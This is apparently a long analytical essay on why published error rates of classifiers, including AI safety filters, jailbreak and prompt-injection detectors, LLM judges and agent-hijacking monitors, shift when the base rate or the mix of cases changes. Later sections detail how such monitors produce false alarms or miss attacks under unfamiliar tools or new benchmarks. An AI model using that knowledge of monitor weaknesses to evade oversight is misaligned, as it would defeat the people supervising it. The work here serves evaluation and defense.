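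Their example of inputs that cause the class is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose a classifier sees only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day, and that weather and commitments are independent.

| | Pleasant days | Free days | Base rate of golf | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
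| Better weather | 80% | 50% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fewer commitments | 50% | 80% | 40% | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is 1 throughout, since the golfer never plays in bad weather. The base rate rises from 25% to 40% in both later periods, but the false-positive rate doubles in one and halves in the other. Re-weighting the test result to the new base rate predicts a precision of 0.67 for both periods, which is wrong in each case. To predict the precision, a reader would have to know why the golfer is playing more often.

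Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this for golf but replied that in many problems the class causes the inputs. An infection causes fever, coughing and weakness. During an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have the same symptoms in the same proportions as before. In another of their examples, the heating elements in a factory that coats fluorescent tubes fail more often as they age, but each failure leaves the same kind of uneven coating. A test for the infection or the fault should therefore keep the same error rates.

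Fawcett and Flach conceded the point about subclasses, using their own work on mobile phone fraud. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and each group behaves differently. Suppose the only legitimate customers are business users and teenagers, and a fraud detector wrongly flags 2% of the business accounts and 10% of the teenagers' accounts. Its false-positive rate is 3.6% if teenagers hold a fifth of these accounts and 6% if they hold half. The subclass mix, meaning the proportions of easier and harder cases within a true class, can therefore change the error rates even where the class causes the inputs.

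The two sides agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how much it matters in practice. Fawcett and Flach thought it impossible to say which direction of causation is more common in machine learning, and they supported Webb and Ting's advice to test the assumption on real problems.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, did test it, on medical models. Diagnosis usually works backwards from symptoms to the disease that caused them, while prognosis works forwards from a patient's present condition to a later outcome. If only the distribution of the cause changes, a diagnostic model should keep its sensitivity and specificity. A prognostic model should instead keep its calibration, so that its risk estimates stay accurate.

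The data came from 1,170 studies that re-tested 342 models of cardiovascular disease on new patients. The variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam also notes that many diagnostic models use risk factors such as age, which the disease does not cause, and that reviews have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

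The theory also suggests that if a model's sensitivity, specificity and calibration all stay the same at a new hospital, the two hospitals' patients were probably too similar to test the model properly.

A third possibility is that something else causes both the input and the class. Van Amsterdam gives the example of predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, where smoking causes both. In a population with fewer smokers, the share of cancer patients with yellow fingers can change, and so can the share of people with yellow fingers who have cancer. This means neither the error rates nor the calibration is guaranteed to stay the same.

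### A detector for which re-weighting fails

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but P(true class | input) stays the same. Re-weighted estimates can then be badly wrong even when the new base rate is known exactly.

Take an invented detector that sees two types of content. Type A is harmful 10% of the time and type B is harmful 60% of the time. The detector flags everything of type B and nothing of type A. The test set has equal amounts of each type, while 90% of live content is type A. In 1,000 cases of each:

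| | Test: harmful | Test: benign | Live: harmful | Live: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (not flagged) | 50 | 450 | 90 | 810 |
| Type B (flagged) | 300 | 200 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 150 | 850 |

The detector and the content of each type are unchanged, but the base rate falls from 0.35 to 0.15. Sensitivity falls from 0.86 (300 of 350) to 0.40 (60 of 150), because most of the harmful content is now type A, which the detector never flags. The false-positive rate falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

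A reader who re-weights the test results to the correct base rate of 0.15 gets a precision of 0.33. The true precision is 0.60, the same as in the test, because every flagged item is still of type B. The reader overestimates false alarms and greatly underestimates misses, expecting about 21 missed harmful items per 1,000 when there are 90.

Here, the flag rate would reveal the problem. The detector flags 10% of live content, but its published false-positive rate is 31%, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible base rate of −38%. A smaller change in the mix could cause a similar error without such an obvious sign.

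Precision can change under covariate shift. It stays the same here because the flag records the type exactly, and the type is all that matters. If the detector also flagged 10% of type A at random, its precision would fall from 0.55 in the test to 0.36 in live use. Re-weighting would predict 0.29, so neither the test precision nor the re-weighted one would be correct.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that label shift still holds when the inputs are reduced to a simpler summary, such as a yes-or-no flag. Covariate shift generally still holds only if the summary keeps all the information about the class that the inputs contained. A flag rarely does, so an outsider who sees only flags can use label shift, if it holds, much more easily than covariate shift.

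### Which pattern do AI evaluations follow?

Some evaluations define the positive class by what someone set out to do, so the class comes before the input. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Similarly, an attacker decides to hijack an AI agent and then writes the prompt injection. If more attackers arrive and use the same methods in the same proportions, the base rate rises but the error rates should stay the same. Detecting AI-made text is similar because the words depend on whether a person or a model wrote them. Both tasks still have the subclass problem, because attackers use different methods and text generators have different styles.

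*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same task can have either causal direction, depending on how researchers collect the data. If writers state their intent before they write, the intent causes the text, but if other people label the intent after reading the text, the text causes the label.

Safety evaluations often infer intent from the text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, uses a grader that reads the conversation and rates the user's intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. The "unclear" rating covers requests that could serve either purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing software or someone planning to attack it.

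A grader that sees only those words will give them the same label everywhere, but the share of senders who are attackers may be much higher on a public chatbot than on a company's internal tool. Error rates measured against such labels are a poor guide to how often a system stops people who mean harm.

Other safety filters take the true class from a written policy instead of trying to judge intent. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that classify messages under a policy the developer supplies. If the policy is precise enough, the text alone determines whether a message breaks it, so P(true class | input) is always 0 or 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the covariate-shift assumption then holds automatically, and that the label-shift assumption can hold at the same time.

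This makes the causal argument less decisive for policy labels. Although the text determines the label, re-weighting still works if all kinds of violation become rarer in the same proportion, but not if only the easily detected kinds do. A buyer of such a filter should therefore check whether the mix of violations, and the mix of permitted messages, resembles the test set. The buyer must also use the policy that was used to label the test set, because a different policy changes the true classes, and re-weighting the old error rates can't correct for that.

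When an LLM judge grades answers, question difficulty acts like smoking in the lung cancer example. It affects both whether an answer is correct and how easily the judge can tell. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as judges of answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The judges accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but how often they rejected wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty.

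Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers to easy questions and 70% of those to hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, 60% of the answers are correct and the judge's sensitivity is 0.89. If 90% of the questions are hard, the share of correct answers falls to 36% and the sensitivity falls to 0.76. The base rate and the sensitivity change together because both depend on the share of hard questions.

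Comparing two models raises a similar problem. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a judge for such a comparison and notes that the comparison fits label shift as long as the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges have more trouble spotting the errors of stronger models, so equal accuracy is doubtful when one model is much better than the other.

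Predicting what an AI agent will do next, as the monitors in *PreAct-Bench* do, resembles medical prognosis. The agent's early steps may help cause a later unethical act, or its instructions may cause both. Flores and colleagues assume label shift for diagnosis but say that predicting later outcomes often requires different methods. The published sensitivity of such a monitor is therefore less likely to hold in a new setting than that of a detector for attacks that have already happened.

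The way developers build a test set can also determine whether label shift holds, regardless of the causal direction between class and input. If they label a random sample of live traffic, keep all the harmful prompts and discard benign ones at random, the prompts within each class still match that traffic. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that most tests of base-rate estimators create label shift by discarding cases of one class at random. They add that label shift is difficult to achieve or verify in practice. If developers write the harmful prompts themselves, or use a model to search for them, the test may contain a different mix of harmful prompts from live traffic even before that traffic changes.

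### Results by true class and results by kind of input

Many evaluations report accuracy separately for each kind of input, such as each topic, language or difficulty level. These accuracies can also be re-weighted, but doing so corrects for a change in the mix of inputs rather than in the base rates of the classes.

The detector that flags only type B is right on 90% of type A and 60% of type B. Two live populations both have a base rate of 15%. In the first, the mix of types has changed to 90% type A, as before. In the second, harmful content has become rarer by the same proportion within both types, which is label shift.

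| | Mix of types changed | Harmful content became rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of type B | 10% | 39% |
| True accuracy | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy predicted from results by true class | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy predicted from results by type | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| True precision | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Precision predicted from results by true class | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Precision predicted from results by type | 0.60 | 0.60 |

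Results by true class give the right answer under label shift. Results by type give the right answer when only the mix of types changes and the share of harmful content within each type stays the same. An operator can tell which correction to use by counting types, which doesn't require knowing which items are harmful. The base rate doesn't help, because it is 15% in both populations. Under label shift, 39% of live content would be type B, so a measured share near 10% would rule out label shift.

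Results by category are most useful for benchmarks where accuracy differs by category and nobody expects the categories themselves to change. Even then, a company that re-weights the results to its own mix of topics will get the wrong overall accuracy if its users' questions on those topics are harder than the benchmark's.

A developer can cover both kinds of change by publishing error rates for each true class within each kind of input. These rates also help when the subclass mix changes. González and colleagues describe one such change, in which one kind of positive case becomes more common while the negative cases stay the same. For example, a filter might catch 95% of violent prompts and 70% of self-harm prompts. If self-harm grows from half of the harmful prompts to 80%, the filter's sensitivity falls from 0.825 to 0.75. Readers can calculate this drop only if they have the separate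 rates.

For the finer breakdown, the reader needs a base rate for each kind of input, and the developer needs enough test cases in every group. If 500 harmful prompts are split equally among ten topics, a measured sensitivity of 0.90 on one topic's 50 prompts has a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.96. The calculation still assumes that the mix of cases within each group stays the same, so it would miss a change from direct to disguised requests about a single topic.

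## How well do error rates carry over to populations with other base rates?

The example detector wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts, but this is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary prompts and 41% of harmless look-alikes, such as a novelist's question about how a character might poison someone. If look-alikes make up a tenth of the benign test prompts, the average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%. Live users may send more or fewer look-alikes than that, which changes the false-positive rate even if the detector treats each kind of prompt exactly as before:

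| Look-alikes as a share of benign prompts | False-positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate | False alarms per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.34 | 2 |
| 10% (the test set) | 5% | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 13% | 0.07 | 14 |

A reader who knows the exact base rate and re-weights the published 5% predicts a precision of 0.15 in all three populations. Webb and Ting's argument about subclasses implies that such errors are possible. Their size in practice depends on the detector and on how much the mix changes.

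### Look-alikes, short texts and failed attacks

Several recent papers report separate false-positive rates for different kinds of harmless input. *SelfGuard* (2026) presents a detector of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The detector wrongly flagged 6.9% of 218 harmless role-playing prompts and 18.4% of 218 harmless prompts with safety-sensitive wording. A competing detector flagged 34% of the role-playing prompts.

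Some detectors are much less affected by the mix. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested safety filters on benign prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of them. Another filter, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, so a buyer of Granite would need to know how often users write such words. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the filter Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts designed to provoke needless refusals (2.2%). That difference could be due to chance, so a buyer of Llama Guard could probably ignore the proportions of these two kinds of prompt.

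The same change can also raise one detector's false-positive rate and lower another's. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set the thresholds of detectors of AI-written text to flag 5% of 200-token human texts (a token is a word or part of a word). On 10-token human texts, the Binoculars detector flagged 29%, while one based on log-likelihood flagged 1%. If a fifth of the human texts on a website were 10 tokens long and the rest were 200, Binoculars would flag 9.8% of the site's human texts instead of 5%.

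Length is easy to measure, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each length. In the paper's tests, this kept the average false-positive rate at 5%, but none of the three detectors caught 80% of the AI-written texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much the mix of negatives affects detectors of hijacked AI agents. Their detector with an AUROC of 0.879 caught 77% of attacks. It flagged 11.8% of benign sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. Hard negatives made up 27% of the negatives in the test set, so the overall false-positive rate was 19.2%. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 0.076 with this mix, 0.117 with only benign sessions and 0.039 with only hard negatives.

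Changing the mix of negatives to all benign sessions has the same effect on precision as raising the attack rate from 2% to 3.2%. Changing it to all hard negatives has the same effect as halving the attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of negatives as on the attack rate. That is true for modest changes in the attack rate, but not over the full range they considered, 1% to 10%, where precision with the original mix rises from 0.039 to 0.31.

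The detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, which are unsuccessful attempts to hijack the agent. Abbasi and colleagues count these as negatives but exclude them from the 19.2%. A company that is attacked often would see many failed attacks, and if all its negatives were of this kind, precision at a 2% attack rate would be about 0.067. Its security staff might want to be alerted to failed attacks, though. Those alerts would then count as correct, and the published rates would not measure the detector's errors as the staff define them.

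### Thousands of medical studies

Medicine has far more evidence on this than AI does, because researchers evaluate the same diagnostic test in many different groups of patients. One analysis covered 6,909 of these evaluations from 92 Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence). It excluded studies where the researchers chose in advance how many sick and healthy people to include. Within each meta-analysis, it sorted the studies into four groups by how common the disease was among the patients.

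Sensitivity was higher and specificity was lower where the disease was more common. The odds of a correct result in the highest-prevalence group were 1.47 times those in the lowest for patients with the disease, and 0.47 times for patients without it. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in the lowest group would have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.90 in the highest, so its false-positive rate would double from 5% to 10%.

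Readers of AI evaluations usually need to go in the other direction, from a balanced test set to a population where positives are rare. If the example detector followed the medical pattern, its sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.86 and its false-positive rate from 5% to 2.4%. Re-weighting the original rates would then overestimate false alarms and underestimate misses. At a 1% base rate, precision would be 0.26 instead of the predicted 0.15, and the detector would miss 14% of harmful prompts instead of 10%. This is only an illustration, since going from 50% to 1% is a bigger change than the difference between groups in most of these meta-analyses.

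In an earlier analysis of 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, the change in sensitivity or specificity between the lowest and highest prevalence varied by test, from 0 to 40 percentage points. The link with prevalence was statistically significant in eight of the 23 meta-analyses. Specificity again tended to fall as prevalence rose, but sensitivity did not change in a consistent direction.

One of those meta-analyses covers CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, the estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and the specificity fell from 97% to 58%. If a doctor's patients have a 30% chance of an embolism before the scan, a positive scan raises the chance to 89%, based on the likelihood ratio of 18 estimated for that prevalence. A doctor who instead took the ratio of 6.2 from a study with a prevalence of 57% and correctly re-weighted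 it to 30% would get 73%, which is 16 points too low.

These averages can't be used as a correction factor. In most of the 23 meta-analyses the link was too weak to detect, and a reader can't know in advance whether a particular AI detector will behave like the CT scan or like the tests in those meta-analyses.

### The spectrum effect

The usual explanation for why error rates differ between populations is that disease comes in degrees. Tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the line between sick and healthy, so the error rates depend on how many people are near it. Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. Usher-Smith and colleagues call the resulting variation in error rates the spectrum effect.

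Harmfulness comes in degrees too. Suppose a policy draws a line between harmful and benign prompts, and a filter's chance of flagging a prompt depends on which side of the line it is on and how close it is:

| Kind of prompt | Chance of a flag | Test set, per 1,000 | Live traffic, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | 1% | 350 | 890 |
| Borderline but benign | 30% | 150 | 70 |
| Borderline and harmful | 70% | 150 | 30 |
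| Clearly harmful | 99% | 350 | 10 |

The base rate of harmful prompts is 50% in the test and 4% in live traffic. Sensitivity falls from 0.90 in the test to 0.77 in live traffic, because most harmful live prompts are borderline. The false-positive rate also falls, from 9.7% to 3.1%, because most benign live prompts are far from borderline. Re-weighting the test results to a 4% base rate predicts a precision of 0.28 and about four missed harmful prompts per 1,000 prompts. The true precision is 0.51, with about nine missed per 1,000.

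Usher-Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a continuous trait such as blood sugar. They lowered the average level in the population and kept the diagnostic cut-off fixed, so the disease became rarer. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Over the range they simulated, each changed by up to about 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

A test set can also leave out borderline cases, which makes the test look better than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In one study, 40 infected patients come from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls come from its orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, of the general population, 10% of people are infected, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. For a family doctor whose patients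 also have a 10% infection rate, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's figures and a 50% chance based on the second's.

An AI benchmark that combines blatant jailbreaks with routine coding questions resembles the study with the orthopaedic patients. Re-weighting its results would overstate precision, whereas re-weighting understated it in the four-row example. A reader needs to know how the developers chose the cases in each class to tell which error to expect.

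### Is the base rate itself responsible?

The medical analyses compare different studies, so they can't show that a higher prevalence causes a test's error rates to change. Adding more healthy people to a sample doesn't change sensitivity, as long as the sick people stay the same. Both analyses acknowledge this and treat prevalence as a sign of other differences between the studies, such as sicker patients at specialist hospitals.

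Some of those differences wouldn't apply to an AI detector with a fixed threshold, because they come from doctors' expectations. Doctors who expect to find a disease may be quicker to interpret an unclear scan as positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity where the disease is common.

Mistakes in the reference labels can also create the medical pattern, and these do affect AI evaluations. Suppose a detector is perfect, but reviewers wrongly label 1% of benign prompts as harmful. If 5,000 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the reviewers label 5,050 as harmful and the detector flags 5,000 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 0.99. If only 100 are harmful, the reviewers label 199 as harmful and the same detector flags 100 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 0.50. Similarly, if reviewers overlook some harmful prompts, measured specificity is lower where harm is common.

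If populations with different base rates usually also differ in other ways that change the error rates, a re-weighted prediction will be wrong whichever difference is responsible. A large gap between the base rates in testing and deployment is therefore a reason to trust the published error rates less. Knowing the cause matters less to someone re-weighting a result than to a scientist, but it would help them choose a better correction.

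Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, show why with a model of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the model, people get the disease if they have certain causes that every case requires, plus either the variant or an alternative cause such as the effects of smoking. In the first population, the prevalence of the disease is 10.9% and the variant predicts it with a precision of 0.300. In the second, the variant, the required causes and the alternative causes are all more common, and the prevalence is 17.6%.

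| Method | Predicted precision in the second population |
|---|---|
| Keep the old precision | 0.300 |
| Keep sensitivity and specificity, and re-weight | 0.429 |
| Raise the odds of the variant and both kinds of cause by the same factor | 0.382 |
| True value | 0.400 |

Re-weighting comes much closer than keeping the old precision, although sensitivity and specificity both change slightly. The third method does best here, but the example suits it because all three factors became more common. If only the variant had become more common, precision would have stayed at 0.300 and re-weighting would have made the prediction worse. Sadatsafavi and colleagues conclude that precision, sensitivity and specificity are not intrinsic to a marker.

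### Re-weighted predictions and measured results

To check a re-weighted prediction properly, researchers need error rates from one population and the base rate and precision from another. The resampling experiments by Godau and by Jaspers and colleagues don't provide this check, because both populations came from the same pool of images.

Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) provide one such check in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*. A workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub follows to build and test software automatically, and a "smell" is a pattern in it that may waste resources or weaken security, such as a job without a time limit. They asked AI models whether particular workflows had particular smells. The answer was yes for half of the 1,710 questions in their benchmark, and for 31.5% of the 874 questions they asked about 46 other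 workflows.

For a model called Jev 1.13, Gheyi and colleagues used the benchmark error rates to predict the precision on the other workflows. Applying the same formula to their figures for two more models gives the rest of this table:

| | Jev 1.13 | GPT Decisions | Tev1 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, benchmark | 72.5% | 59.1% | 41.2% |
| Sensitivity, other workflows | 81.8% | 76.4% | 66.8% |
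| False-positive rate, benchmark | 9.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
| False-positive rate, other workflows | 14.9% | 12.9% | about 18% |
| Precision, benchmark | 88.5% | 88.0% | 65.7% |
| Precision, re-weighted prediction | 77.9% | 77.1% | about 47% |
| Precision, other workflows | 71.7% | 73.2% | 62.8% |

The figures for Tev1 4B are approximate because it failed on one workflow, which slightly changes the base rate.

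For Jev 1.13, re-weighting removed nearly two-thirds of the error from assuming that the benchmark precision still applied. The remaining error of six points looks small partly because the false-positive rate and sensitivity both rose, which had opposite effects on precision. The false-positive rate rose by more than half, and if only that had changed, precision would have been 69%.

The predicted odds that a Jev alert was correct were 1.4 times the actual odds. This factor would be the same at every base rate if the error rates from the benchmark and from the other workflows both stayed constant. Where 10% of the answers are yes, precision would then be 46% with the benchmark rates and 38% with the rates from the other workflows.

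Re-weighting failed badly for Tev1 4B. It predicted a precision 16 points too low, while the unadjusted benchmark figure was off by only three points. The unadjusted figure was close by luck, because the base rate fell while the model's error rates improved greatly, and the effects of these two changes on precision nearly cancelled.

Sensitivity rose for all three models, which suggests that the positive cases in the other workflows were easier. Of those cases, 72% were smells that a model can mostly identify from one part of the file, while the rest require wider context. All three models do better on the first kind, which made up about half of all the questions in the benchmark. The benchmark left out any case where its human annotators disagreed with the rule-based program that had proposed it. This probably removed some difficult negatives and so made the benchmark's false-positive rates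 too low. The 46 workflows come from only 23 software projects, so some of the differences could be chance.

### A prediction within 3.3%

A study of financial data reports a much more accurate prediction. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, examined a program that searches stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements. Official calendars list every announcement, so they could check each detection. They ran the program on three sets of dates:

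| Dates searched | Base rate | Announcements detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 of 140 (0.90) | None possible | 1.00 |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 111 of 164 (0.68) | 11 of 36 (0.31) | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 109 of 165 (0.66) | 487 of 1,404 (0.35) | 0.183 |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets gives a prediction of 0.955 for the third, which is 422% too high. Huang and colleagues used Bayes' rule and predicted 0.177, which is 3.3% too low.

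However, they took the sensitivity from the third set and used a false-positive rate of 0.361, which they derived mathematically for random price movements. If they had also taken the false-positive rate from the third set, the formula would have matched the measured precision exactly, because it would only have rearranged the same counts. The close match therefore shows that the derived rate was close to the third set's measured rate of 0.35, but it doesn't test whether sensitivity carries over.

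Sensitivity was 0.90 on the Federal Reserve meetings, but it did not carry over to the third set. Combining 0.90 with the derived false-positive rate gives a precision of 0.23 on the third set, about a quarter too high. Someone with results from only the first two sets would also predict about 0.23, by combining their sensitivities and using the false-positive rate from the first Fridays. That rate is based on 36 dates without an announcement, so it could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.47. The predicted precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.34, a range that includes the true value.

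A prediction of 0.23 is still far better than 0.955, because correcting for a fall in the base rate from above 80% to about 10% matters much more than a moderate error in sensitivity. The false-positive rate was also unusually likely to stay the same. The program's threshold contained a scaling mistake that made it react to about a third of ordinary price movements, and these differ little from one day to the next, much less than benign prompts do.

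### Medical AI in hospitals

Commercial AI systems that detect pulmonary embolism on scans show how wrong re-weighting can be. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) compared two systems' results in practice with the figures submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One searches scans that doctors ordered because they suspected an embolism, and the other searches scans taken for other reasons.

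| | Suspected embolism, FDA figures | Suspected embolism, in practice | Incidental embolism, FDA figures | Incidental embolism, in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 99.1% | 90.1% | 99.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 9.6 | 96 | 9.1 | about 370 |

At a base rate of 10%, the FDA figures for the first system give a precision of 52%, while the figures from practice give 91%. A hospital that re-weighted the FDA figures would have expected nearly one false alarm for every true alert, but the real number was about one for every eleven. It would also have expected the system to miss 5% of embolisms, but the system missed 13%.

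The spectrum effect would lower sensitivity and raise specificity when a disease becomes rarer, but a higher threshold would also do both. The paper notes that the manufacturer's figures came from a selected group of patients and had their own operating point, so either explanation is possible. The direction of the change isn't reliable either. The paper cites a 2025 meta-analysis of FDA-approved embolism systems in which specificity fell from 0.94 in the developers' own validation to 0.88 elsewhere, while sensitivity hardly changed.

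Error rates can change even when the AUROC is stable. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a system for reading chest X-rays on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals in Thailand. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROC was still 0.983, but sensitivity at the original threshold had dropped to 67%. The system still gave most diseased lungs higher scores than healthy ones, but many diseased lungs now scored below the threshold. Only 118 of the cases had atelectasis, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 75%. A hospital could reverse much of the drop by choosing a new threshold, but an outsider re-weighting the published sensitivity would not know that it had dropped.

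### AI-written essays

The false-positive rate of AI-text detectors is unusually easy to check, because almost nobody used AI to write essays before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran commercial detectors on old admissions essays. Two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, had low false-positive rates that matched earlier analyses, so the published rates carried over to these essays.

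They did so only for the strictest definition of a flag. The detectors can also label a text "mixed", meaning partly written by AI. When the researchers counted mixed labels as flags and also accepted lower-confidence ones, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. A university that counts flags differently therefore can't use the published rate.

False-positive rates have been much higher for other writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these human-written essays. If 10% of a set of essays were AI-written and the detectors caught all of them, precision would still be only 15%. GPTZero was one of the seven, but Liang and colleagues tested it in 2023, so the result doesn't show how the current version would do on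 the same essays. It does show, however, that a low false-positive rate for one group of writers can't be assumed for another.

A university with an archive of essays that predate AI writing tools can measure the false-positive rate for its own applicants without labelling anything, so it needs only the sensitivity from other research. The admissions study did this, using earlier findings on how often the detectors miss text written entirely by AI. Measuring the false-positive rate locally removes much of the uncertainty about precision at low base rates, but the estimated number of undetected AI-written essays still depends on the sensitivity taken from elsewhere.

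## What makes error rates change after deployment?

Deployment can change a system's error rates even if the operator's users resemble the people in the test. Agents get new tools, another filter may screen the prompts first, and attackers learn what gets blocked. A reader can still correct the published rates for some of these changes, but others require someone to measure the rates again.

### New tools and new data

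Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls, such as sending an email or opening a file, to detect whether the agent has been hijacked. A company's agents will often use tools that were not in the detector's training data. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, the researchers hid some or all of the tool names in the same test sessions, which kept the attack rate and the mix of cases constant.

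| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The ranking reversed completely. When about half of the tool calls used known tools, counting tools no longer did better than using behaviour alone. The false-positive rates changed even more. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector's original rates give a precision of 0.238, but with a false-positive rate of 0.737 its precision would be at most 0.027, even if it caught every attack.

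The sequence detector represents every unknown tool by a single input that never occurred in training, so that input's effect on the score is arbitrary. In this case the input pushed harmless sessions towards "attack". Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training largely prevented these false alarms, keeping the false-positive rate between 0.05 and 0.07, although the AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

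An operator can get warning of a change in error rates without labelling any sessions, by counting unknown tools or checking the flag rate. With no known tools and a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector would flag over 72% of sessions, and the Rogan-Gladen formula would put the attack rate above 100%. But the operator can't work out the new error rates from these warnings. Abbasi and colleagues also tried resetting the thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain, to restore the original share of alerts. The false-positive rate of the detector that counts tools fell from at least 0.50 to between 0.22 and 0.31, but the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

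Performance fell more when detectors were tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. Detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs. Guessing would score 0.50. One detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so its alerts carried no information. A detector that reads the full text had an AUROC of 0.996 on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo sessions, but 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and in none of its harmless ones, so a detector can do well there just by recognising those phrases.

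*When Benchmarks Lie* makes a similar case about classifiers of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. Abbasi and colleagues cite its finding that training and testing on the same mix of datasets overstated AUROC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points, compared with testing on a dataset left out of training.

The monitor AlignmentCheck did better on AgentDojo. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open model and no training on either benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.930, but it still flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it caught 88% of hijacked sessions on AgentDojo and 87% on AgentDrift, but its false-positive rate was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. A reader who re-weighted the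 AgentDojo rates to a 2% attack rate would expect a precision of 0.32, but the monitor's precision on AgentDrift at that attack rate would be 0.054. Some of that gap arises because AgentDrift's harmless sessions are deliberately difficult.

Error rates can also differ between synthetic and real data when the detector has trained on both. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They tested it on both kinds of conversation at the same thresholds:

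| Test data | Harmful conversations caught | Benign conversations flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.21% | 82% |
| From deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% | 36% |

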